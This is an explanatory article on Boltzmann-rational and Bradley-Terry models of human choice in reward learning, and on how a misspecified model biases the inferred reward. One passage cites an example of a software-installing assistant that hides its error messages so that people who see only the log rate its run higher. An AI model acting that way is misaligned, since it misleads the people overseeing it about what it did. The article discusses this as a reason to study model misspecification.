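# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice in reward learning, and how a wrong model biases the inferred reward

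## Rewards, returns and learning them from choices

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their choices. This requires a model of how wants lead to choices. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of a person choosing a course of events grows exponentially with the value they put on it. Inverting this model turns observed choices into estimates of value. If the person chooses in some other way, the method still produces estimates, but they can be wrong in ways that no amount of further data corrects.

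The need for such methods comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to specify that reward, which is easy in a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to define the reward in terms of a robot's sensors. The paper adds that a simple approximation of the intended reward will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote it.

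### States, actions and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents in textbook form. A taxi crossing a city can illustrate each of its parts.

- A state *s* is the situation at one moment: the taxi is on a particular stretch of road.
- An action *a* is something the agent can do in that state: turn left at the next junction.
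- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action and nothing earlier: on an icy night, a left turn puts the taxi on the intended street 95 times in 100.
- A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state: at this junction, left with probability 0.7 and straight on with probability 0.3.
- The reward function *R* gives a number to each state: −30 for a stretch of road that takes thirty seconds to drive.
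- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1, and with γ = 1 delay makes no difference.

A trajectory is a sequence of states from start to end, *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, with the actions included where they matter. A segment is a piece of a trajectory. The return function *G* gives a number to a whole trajectory, and textbooks define it as the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

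G(s₀, …, s_T) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

A taxi ride over three stretches of 30, 20 and 40 seconds has a return of −90 if γ = 1, and −80.4 if γ = 0.9. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of *G* over the trajectories the policy produces. Kaufmann and colleagues attach rewards to pairs of state and action, while *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) attaches them to states alone, which is simpler and enough for most purposes here.

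The formula derives *G* from *R*, but *G* can also be defined directly, as any function that assigns a number to each trajectory. For example, a passenger may want one look at the river, from any street, and gain nothing from a second look. This passenger can rank whole rides, but if some rides pass one riverside street and others pass two, no fixed value per street will add up to this passenger's returns. Lang and colleagues call a return function time-separable if some reward function produces it by the discounted sum, and non-separable if no reward function on the given states can. Most reward learning assumes separability, usually without saying so, and it matters a good deal whether real people's returns are separable.

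### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. Reward learning is the inverse problem, in which an observer sees the choices but not *R* or *G* and tries to infer one of them.

To infer returns from a person's choices, an observer needs a model of how that person chooses, and the inference is only as good as the model. Suppose a driver takes the long road by the river when a bridge offers a shorter way. If the driver always takes the road with the highest return, then the river road has a return at least as high as the bridge. If the driver has not heard that the bridge reopened last week, the observer learns nothing from the same choice about how the driver would value the two roads with both open. If the driver takes a wrong turn one time in five, the choice is weak evidence and the observer needs to see more choices.

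Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three most common models. Under optimality, the person never makes a mistake. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person chooses by a softmax, so the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times a parameter β, the inverse temperature. Causal entropy maximisation is similar, but the person trades off reward against keeping their actions random at each step. Skalse and Abate argue that people's preferences affect their behaviour in far more complicated ways than these models allow. A model is misspecified if it differs from how the person actually chooses, so every model in common use is misspecified to some degree, though it is harder to tell whether the degree matters.

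Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace the inverse problem to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell (2000) brought it into artificial intelligence with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which gave three algorithms for extracting a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour was optimal. Real behaviour is rarely optimal, and several groups later moved to models with noise. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a model that makes higher-reward paths exponentially more probable. In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from a person's preferences between behaviours, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled that idea up to deep neural networks. Developers have since used versions of it to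 fine-tune language models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour, a problem that remains even when the model of choice is correct. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited choice data would determine it, up to stated transformations such as adding the same constant to every return. *R* is badly unidentifiable under the optimality model, so Ng and Russell had to add a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

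### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner can receive human choices as demonstrations or comparisons. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and so chooses one course of action from all those available. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two trajectories or trajectory segments. The most common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward from comparisons and then trains an agent on it.

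Ziebart and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations. They collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving, and matched it to a road network with over 300,000 states. Each stretch of road had a reward equal to a weighted sum of its features, such as road type, speed and number of lanes, and the reward of a route was the sum over its stretches. They fitted the weights to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driven distance in 53% of cases, against 43% for a baseline that always predicted the fastest route. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, because different sets of weights can predict much the same routes.

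People cannot demonstrate some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. They therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's own behaviour and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network assigned a reward to each step. The program summed the rewards over each clip, converted the difference between the two sums into a predicted probability of preference, and adjusted the network to fit the recorded answers. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's current rewards and produced new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and the experiments with human feedback on standard benchmark tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

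The separability assumption enters this procedure through the sum. Christiano and colleagues define preferences as "generated by" a reward function if the person prefers whichever segment has the larger total. In some of their experiments, a program stood in for the person and answered by exactly that rule. Those runs test the learning algorithm, but they cannot expose a fault in the assumption because the program satisfied it by construction. The runs with human contractors are a better test, though the benchmark tasks came with scores that are themselves sums over steps, so non-separable preferences may have had little chance to affect the choices. Christiano and colleagues note that the assumption could be loosened. In one footnote they suggest rewards that depend on the whole sequence of observations so far, and in another they observe that leaving out the discount amounts to treating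 the person as indifferent to when things happen within a segment.

Kaufmann and colleagues argue for learning from comparisons because good demonstrations are often unavailable, a learner that imitates them struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons avoid these problems, but each one records a single choice between two options, while a demonstration records a whole sequence of decisions. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation that which kind of feedback is more informative depends on β, which sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Comparisons were more informative for very error-prone people, and demonstrations for reliable ones. With both kinds of feedback, the learner needs a model of how the person chooses, and it infers the reward less accurately if that model is wrong.

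### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error is one of two reasons an inferred reward can be wrong, and it shrinks with more data. Suppose a person prefers one trajectory to another with probability 0.73. The observed share will typically miss that figure by about 4 percentage points in 100 comparisons, and by about 0.4 in 10,000. For demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues point to standard bounds under which the error falls with the number of recorded trips and grows only logarithmically with the number of road features.

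Bias is the error that remains with unlimited data. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can suppress its error messages. A person who sees only the log may prefer the run with the hidden error to the run with the visible one. If the learner assumes that the person saw everything, it will infer that hiding the error has a higher return, and more comparisons will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* is motivated by the concern that misspecified models may lead to such systematic errors on real data.

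If the model is misspecified, there may be no reward function that reproduces the person's choice probabilities. Christiano and colleagues fit the reward by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. With unlimited data, the best fit is the member of the assumed model class whose choice probabilities are closest, in cross-entropy, to the true ones. The learner passes this best fit to the agent even if it is poor.

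### A world with two states

A world with two states, A and B, and trajectories of two steps is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has four possible trajectories: AA, AB, BA and BB. With γ = 1, the order of events does not matter by itself. For example, B could mean watering a plant on a given day, and A leaving it alone. A demonstration is a choice of one of the four trajectories, and a person can compare six different pairs.

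Person 1 has a thirsty plant and values each visit to B at 1. Person 2 has a plant that needs water once in the two days, so they want exactly one visit to B, though watering it twice is a little better than not watering it.

| Trajectory | Return for Person 1 | Return for Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 3 |
| BA | 1 | 3 |
| BB | 2 | 1 |

Person 1's returns are separable, with R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1. Person 2's returns are not separable, because getting AA and BB right would require R(A) = 0 and R(B) = ½, which would give AB a return of ½ instead of 3. Person 2 still has a clear and sensible preference over what happens in the two days, even though it can't be split into a value for each day.

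To model such people, a learner can either fit one reward per state and add the rewards along each trajectory, as Christiano and colleagues do, or fit one number to each trajectory directly, which Lang and colleagues consider. In this world, adding state rewards requires two numbers instead of four. With ten steps it would still require two, while fitting each trajectory separately would require 1,024. Adding also provides the reward per step that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms use. However, it assumes from the start that the person is not Person 2.

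The returns that drive a person's choices may differ from the returns the person would endorse with full information. In the example of the hidden error message, the person's real return function can be separable while the one behind their choices might not be, because it rests on guesses about what the log doesn't show. A learner that doesn't assume separability would then recover the returns behind the choices, including the effect of those guesses. The four cases below therefore refer to the returns that drive the choices. They assume that the learner's softmax rule and β are correct and that it has unlimited comparisons of every pair.

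| | Learner assumes separability (one reward per state) | Learner does not (one number per trajectory) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are separable (Person 1) | The model is correct. The learner recovers 0, 1, 1, 2 up to an added constant. | The learner recovers the same returns, but needs more data to reach a given accuracy. |
| Returns are non-separable (Person 2) | The model is misspecified. No pair of rewards gives 0, 3, 3, 1, so the learner ends at a best fit and a bias remains. | The learner recovers 0, 3, 3, 1 up to an added constant, with no reward per state behind them. |

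## The softmax model of choice over trajectories

Under Boltzmann rationality, a person who can choose any trajectory in a set *C* picks trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | C) = exp(βG(τ)) / Σ exp(βG(τ′)), where the sum runs over every τ′ in *C*

Each trajectory has a weight, exp(βG), and its probability is its share of the total weight. With only two trajectories, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βG(τ₁)) leaves a formula that depends on nothing but the difference in return:

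P(τ₁ over τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))) = logistic(β(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues apply it to their pairs of clips.

For Person 2, whose returns are 0 for AA, 3 for AB and BA, and 1 for BB, the weights at β = 1 are 1, 20.1, 20.1 and 2.7. If all four trajectories are available, Person 2 chooses AB and BA each 46% of the time, BB 6% and AA 2%. The table gives the probabilities for pairs at several values of β.

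| Pair | Difference in return | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB over AA | 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| AB over BB | 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| BB over AA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| AB over BA | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Mistakes become rarer as the stakes grow, and β sets how quickly. The formula contains β and *G* only as a product, so Person 2 with β = 2 makes the same choices as someone with β = 1 whose returns are twice as large. A learner that assumes the wrong β will infer returns that are wrong at least in scale.

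### Three derivations

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a formula of this kind in 1959 from an axiom relating choices from large and small sets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states the axiom as a choice in two stages. The probability of choosing *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*} equals the probability of first narrowing the set to {*x*, *y*} and then choosing *x* from that pair. The ratio of P(*x*) to P(*y*) is therefore the same in every set that contains both. If *v*(*x*) is the ratio of P(*x*) to the probability of some fixed reference option, then the probabilities in any set *C* are proportional to *v*. Since they add up to 1, P(*x* | *C*) = *v*(*x*) / Σ*v*(*y*).

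The axiom does not involve returns. The softmax comes from writing *v* as exp(βG). Any positive number can be written this way, so this step adds no assumption if *G* is whatever fits the choices. It becomes a real assumption when *G* has a meaning of its own, such as a sum of per-state rewards.

A second derivation, which the economist Daniel McFadden made standard in his field in the 1970s, supposes that the person always takes the option that seems best at that moment. The apparent value of a trajectory is G(τ) + ε/β, where ε is random noise, drawn independently for each option. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). If the first option's noise happens to be *x*, it beats option *j* whenever the noise on *j* is below *x* + β(G(τ₁) − G(τ_j)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals, and averaging over *x*, gives

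P(τ₁) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−S·exp(−x)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(−β(G(τ₁) − G(τ_j)))

and 1/*S* is the softmax. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 1 that is more than the gap between BB and AA, which is why Person 2 gets that pair wrong about a quarter of the time.

The Gumbel distribution is used mostly for convenience, since normally distributed noise gives a similar curve for two options. Independence is a stronger assumption. The noise can represent either misjudgement or something the person cares about that the observer did not record, such as a forecast of rain. In the first case, Person 2 makes a mistake on the 5% of occasions when they take AA over AB. In the second, the same choices may be sensible.

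Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a third derivation. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the person's average return falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many distributions over trajectories have that average, and Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is the most spread out. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives

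−log p(τ) − 1 + βG(τ) + λ = 0

where λ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 and β is the multiplier on the return constraint. Solving for *p* gives the softmax again, and each shortfall has exactly one β. For Person 2, a shortfall of 0.19 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 1.25 to random choice. A larger shortfall requires a negative β, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

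This derivation concerns what an observer who knows only the average return should assume, not how people think. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the usual justification, that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data. This limits the observer's worst-case loss, but the true distribution may still differ from the maximum-entropy one.

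Jeon and colleagues go further and conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Suppose Person 2 accepts any trajectory with a return of at least 1, and so picks AB, BA and BB a third of the time each. This person satisfices in Simon's sense and never chooses AA, whereas the softmax with the same average return gives AA a probability of 11%, BB 17%, and AB and BA 36% each.

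### Duplicated trajectories

Luce's axiom implies that adding an option to the set never changes the relative odds of the options already there, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Person 2 can choose only between AB and BA and picks each half the time. Person 2 then gets a second watering can and can carry out AB with either the green one or the blue one. All three options have a return of 3, so the softmax gives each a probability of one third. The probability of watering on the second day rises from 0.50 to 0.67, even though Person 2 doesn't care which can they use. With three cans usable only on the second day, the probability of BA would fall to 0.25.

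The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In the Gumbel derivation, the problem comes from assuming independent noise. If Person 2 overrates watering on the second day, they overrate it with either can, but the model draws an independent error for each can, which gives AB two chances to look best.

Demonstrations are especially exposed to this, because a person moving a robot arm past an obstacle has endless nearly identical paths to choose from. Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that the Boltzmann model has its roots in econometrics, where the options are discrete, while human trajectories lie in a continuous space. They correct for similarity by dividing each weight by a count of the trajectories like it:

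P(τ) ∝ exp(βG(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

Here *s* is a similarity that equals 1 for identical trajectories and falls towards 0 as their features become more different, and the sum runs over the whole choice set. With the two cans, the sum is 2 for each version of AB and 1 for BA. Each version of AB then has a probability of 0.25 and BA has 0.50, which restores the original split. If the two versions had a similarity of only 0.5, BA would get 0.43.

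In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that the corrected model explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did. But the correction adds an assumption that could be wrong, because someone has to decide which features make two trajectories similar.

Comparing only two trajectories avoids the duplicate problem, but the assumption of independent noise still matters. If the two trajectories share most of their steps, a person's misjudgement of the shared part cancels, and the choice should be more reliable than the softmax predicts from the difference in return.

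### Corrections, commands and the off switch

Someone who pushes a robot arm aside has not picked a trajectory from a list. Jeon and colleagues bring such behaviour under the same formula with what they call reward-rational choice. It needs a choice set, which contains everything the person could have done instead, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each of those options to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The person then chooses option *c* with probability

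P(c | C) = exp(β·E[G(τ)]) / Σ exp(β·E[G(τ′)]), with τ drawn from ψ(c) and τ′ from ψ(c′) for each c′ in *C*

| Feedback | What the person chooses between | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Pressing: the robot stays where it is from then on. Doing nothing: it carries on. |
| Physical correction | All the pushes the person could give | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point |
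| Instruction | All the things the person could say | An even spread over the trajectories that fit the words |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected it to do. |

Person 2 might instruct a robot to water the plant on exactly one day, to water it on the second day, or to leave it alone. The first instruction fits AB and BA, with an average return of 3. The second fits AB and BB, with an average return of 2. The third fits only AA. With β = 1, the model gives the three instructions probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

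A learner that reasons this way also considers what the person didn't say. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". Standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. They apply the same reasoning to the kind of feedback a person chooses. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough.

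Jeon and colleagues' reward assigns a number to a whole trajectory, so it is a return function, and their formula does not require it to be separable. The choice set is a harder requirement, because the observer knows both options in a comparison but has to guess what the person considered in the other cases. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

They also tested which feedback a learner should ask for, in simulated navigation on grids of 25 by 25 cells. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the test shows how much information each kind of feedback can carry at infinite β, but gives little evidence about noisy people.

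### Choosing trajectories and choosing actions

People carry out a demonstration one action at a time, so an observer can apply the softmax once to the whole trajectory or separately at each action. Jeon and colleagues mention a per-action version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the expected return of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

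The two versions differ even for Person 2. On the first day, both watering and waiting can still lead to a return of 3, so the Q* version gives each a probability of 0.50. Someone who waits then chooses AB over AA 95% of the time, while someone who waters chooses BA over BB 88% of the time. The Q* version therefore gives AB a probability of 0.48 and BA 0.44, while the trajectory softmax gives them 0.46 each.

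The difference disappears if the value of a position takes in all its continuations, and not only the best one. With β = 1, this soft value is

V = log Σ exp(Q(a)), summing over the actions *a* available

For Person 2, the soft value is log(e⁰ + e³) = 3.05 after waiting and log(e³ + e¹) = 3.13 after watering, so the probability of waiting is 0.48. Multiplying this by 0.95, the probability of the second day's action, gives 0.46 for AB, as in the trajectory softmax. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models always agree when the initial state is fixed and each action has only one possible result. The logarithm of each action's probability is Q − V. Summing these along a trajectory cancels every soft value except the first, which leaves the return minus that first value.

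The proof fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person can decline a bet, for a return of 0, or take it and receive 4 or −6 on the toss of a fair coin. The bet has an expected return of −1, so with β = 1 a person who applies the softmax to actions takes it with probability logistic(−1) = 0.27. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the trajectory version, which weights each trajectory by exp(*G*) times the probability of its chance events. Declining has a weight of 1, winning has ½e⁴ = 27.3 and losing has ½e⁻⁶ = 0.001. The model therefore gives a 96% probability that the person takes the bet and wins, although with a fair coin that probability cannot exceed 50%.

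The trajectory model treats how the coin lands as something the person can choose, subject to a penalty that Gleave and Toyer call a "log cost". For one side of a fair coin, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, which is small compared with a return of 4. In their example, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. With enough discounting, the trajectory model prefers the shortcut. Levine attributes the problem to the model valuing a gamble as the logarithm of the average of exp(V), which means one excellent outcome can outweigh many terrible ones.

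The error also affects what a learner infers. Suppose the person in the coin example chooses by actions, and the learner fits the trajectory model to unlimited data. The person declines 73% of the time, wins about 13% of the time and loses about 13% of the time. The trajectory model reproduces these frequencies exactly if winning and losing both have a return of −1, so the learner can't tell from the data that the model is wrong. Because wins and losses were equally common, the learner concludes that the person wanted them equally.

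Ziebart and co-workers repaired the model in 2010 by maximising a different entropy. The entropy of a distribution over trajectories has two parts, one from the world's random transitions and one from the person's choice of actions given what has happened so far. Maximum causal entropy counts only the second. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the part left out as a "bonus entropy", which otherwise draws the model towards places where a lot happens by chance. The soft value of an action then uses the ordinary average over what may follow:

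Q(s, a) = R(s) + E[V(next state)]

This gives −1 for the bet, and so a probability of 0.27. Every prediction is now one that some policy can produce. Maximum entropy over whole paths does not guarantee this in a random world, as *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains. A learner with the repaired model recovers the bet's expected return of −1, but it cannot infer the 4 and the −6 separately unless it sees the person accept or decline bets at other odds.

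*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the trajectory form, with a separate expression for environments where actions have random outcomes. For a taxi driver on ordinary roads the two versions nearly agree, because turning left almost always puts the taxi on the street to the left. Comparisons of finished trajectories avoid the problem because the coin has already landed, so the person can choose between the win and the loss.

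### How well the model describes people

The softmax can represent everything from random to error-free choice with one parameter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among its attractions, along with its derivations from Luce's axiom, from maximum entropy, and from a model in which people spend energy to find out which option is best. The softmax also gives every available option some probability. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, because under a model of perfect choice a single mistake can rule out the true reward function.

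The model's central weakness is that it treats errors as random noise around the best choice. With a positive β, the better of two options always has a probability above one half. But people's errors are often systematic, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of high and low probabilities. For example, many people prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. If the return is the amount of money, no positive β predicts that most people would choose the certain $100.

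The model can fit a preference for the certain $100 if the return *G* rises more slowly than the amount of money, because the certain option can then have the higher expected return. Changing *G* works for many biases, but the learner then treats the bias as part of what the person wants. That may be right for someone who dislikes risk and wrong for someone who misjudged the odds, though both people make the same choice. Changing *G* can't explain framing effects, where people choose differently between the same outcomes when the description changes, because *G* depends only on the outcomes.

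Even with a free *G*, the two-option model makes the testable prediction that log-odds add up. At β = 1, Person 2's log-odds are 2 for AB over BB and 1 for BB over AA, so they must be 3 for AB over AA, even though Person 2's returns are non-separable. If a real person's choices broke this pattern, the softmax would be wrong, and splitting the return differently over the time steps would not make the model fit.

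Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that many decisions are too hard for anyone to solve optimally, so people rely on rules of thumb. In the softmax, the chance of a mistake depends on how much is at stake, not on how hard the problem is. When a chess player overlooks a forced win six moves deep, the whole game is at stake, so the model gives the mistake a very low probability unless β is low. But with a low β, the model also predicts that the same player will often miss a win in one move.

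People may be unable to rank some pairs of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between facing a severe risk of poverty in a democratic country and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments in which people show such gaps in their preferences. Under the softmax model, picking each option half the time implies that the two have equal returns, so adding 1 to the return of one should raise its probability to 0.73 when β = 1. But a person who cannot rank the two may still choose each half the time.

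Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour replacing the softmax with models of resource rationality, in which people make good use of limited time and computing power. With such a model, an observer can infer a goal from a failed plan and give more weight to decisions that the person thought about for longer. However, the observer must also specify how burdensome thinking is for the person, which is hard to measure, and most of these models still represent preferences by a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note another alternative, random-utility models, which add noise to the value of each option and are common in marketing research. With independent Gumbel noise, such a model is equivalent to the softmax, so it can improve on the softmax only if the noise has a different distribution or is correlated between options.

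## Recovering returns from choice probabilities

If a person chooses by the softmax, a learner who knows how often they prefer each trajectory to the others can calculate the returns exactly. The calculation runs the two-option formula backwards. Let *p* be the probability that the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂. Under the softmax, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) equal exp(β(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))), so the logarithm of the odds is

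log(p / (1 − p)) = β(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))

Dividing the log ratio of two trajectories' choice probabilities by β gives the difference in their returns. The learner then picks one trajectory as a reference, sets its return to 0, and computes every other return relative to it.

For Person 2, with β = 1 and AA as the reference, three probabilities are enough.

| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Inferred return of the first trajectory |
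|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB over AA | 0.953 | 20.1 | 3 | 3 |
| BA over AA | 0.953 | 20.1 | 3 | 3 |
| BB over AA | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |

Setting the return of AA to 0 gives returns of 3 for AB, 3 for BA and 1 for BB. No step used a reward for A or for B, so the method also works for non-separable returns. The other three pairs can be used to check the inferred returns, which predict, for example, that AB is chosen over BB with probability 0.881.

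Changing the reference shifts all the returns by the same amount. With BB as the reference, they are −1, 2, 2, 0. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, instead make the values sum to zero, which would give −1.75, 1.25, 1.25, −0.75. Choices depend only on differences between returns, so comparisons can't distinguish these versions. Lang and colleagues state the general result that if the person sees both trajectories in full, the choice probabilities determine *G* up to an added constant. This holds because the logistic function gives a different probability for each difference.

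### Which trajectories to compare

Recovering the returns in a world with *n* trajectories takes only *n* − 1 comparisons. In the ten-step version of the two-state world, that means 1,023 pairs out of a possible 523,776. But the chosen pairs must connect every trajectory to every other, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

Suppose a learner compares AA only with BB, and AB only with BA. It finds that BB is worth 1 more than AA and that AB and BA are worth the same. Returns of 0, *x*, *x* and 1 for AA, AB, BA and BB fit this for any *x*. With *x* = 3 they describe Person 2, and with *x* = ½ they describe someone whose returns are separable, with R(A) = 0 and R(B) = ½. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the general point that if the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, no amount of data will rank items from different groups.

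This can happen when people compare responses from a language model, because both responses usually answer the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned values can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data, and gives the example of data that stay within one domain, such as poems. A neural network trained on such data will still score a poem and a computer program on one scale, but the gap between their scores comes from how the network generalises, because the data contain no choices between poems and programs.

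With limited data, accuracy also depends on how well the comparisons connect the trajectories, since errors add up along a chain. Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network, in which more comparisons between two items mean a lower resistance between them. Their bound on the error in an inferred difference includes the square root of the effective resistance, the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between the two items. Three equal links in a row have three times the resistance of one, which makes this part of the bound about 1.7 times as large. If a learner compares all six pairs in the two-state world equally often, the indirect routes halve the resistance between any two trajectories, compared with their direct link alone. The three pairs that the inversion didn't need therefore make the estimates more accurate.

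### The scale of the returns

The learner has to know β to recover *G* itself. If it assumes β = 1 when Person 2 has β = 2, it will infer returns of 0, 6, 6 and 2. Doubling every return preserves the order of the trajectories and of any gambles between them, so an agent that maximises only these returns will behave correctly.

A learner can therefore leave β unknown and fix the scale by convention. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, rescale their inferred returns so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length. But the scale matters if the agent has to weigh the returns against something else. Suppose a robot's trip to the plant carries a penalty of 4 in Person 2's own units. Watering once is worth 3, so the robot should stay at home. A robot with the doubled returns would value watering at 6 and make the trip.

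β also has to be the same for every pair, or at least vary in a way the learner knows. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, so that each pair has its own multiplier on the difference in value. If the multipliers can take any positive value, the choices reveal only the order of the trajectories. For example, returns of 0, 10, 10, 1 reproduce Person 2's choices exactly if the multiplier is 0.3 for AB or BA against AA, 0.22 for AB or BA against BB, and 1 for BB against AA. If people can also lean towards one option by default, whatever its value, then any returns at all can fit the data. More comparisons of the same kind don't help with this, and neither does a larger neural network.

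### Near-certain choices

The inversion fails if the person never makes mistakes, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds. If Person 2 made no errors, their choices would show only that AB and BA are equally good, BB is worse, and AA is worst. Returns of 0, 3, 3 and 1 for AA, AB, BA and BB fit this order, but so do returns of 0, 100, 100 and 1.

The difference matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can produce BB for certain, or attempt AB, which succeeds one time in ten and otherwise produces AA. The attempt has an expected return of 0.3 under the first set of returns and 10 under the second, while BB has a return of 1 under both. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones, because the rate of mistakes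 shows how far apart two returns are. They warn that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so a learner that assumes the wrong form can infer the wrong gaps.

Someone who makes occasional mistakes can still look error-free in a small sample. In 20 comparisons of AB with AA, Person 2 has a 38% chance of choosing AB every time. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes that if an item wins at least once and never loses, its estimated value diverges to infinity. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that this problem does not arise exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. AB can therefore win every comparison with AA and still have a finite estimate if AA sometimes beats BB and BB sometimes beats AB.

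When *p* is close to 1, a small error in *p* produces a large error in the log-odds, even if the estimate is finite. The slope of the log-odds is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the error is multiplied by roughly that factor. The table assumes β = 1.

| True difference in return | *p* | 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Inferred difference if *p* is measured 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 4 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 | 0.95 |
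| 2 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 22 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 405 | 4.37 |

In the last row, an error of 0.01 in the other direction would give a probability above 1.

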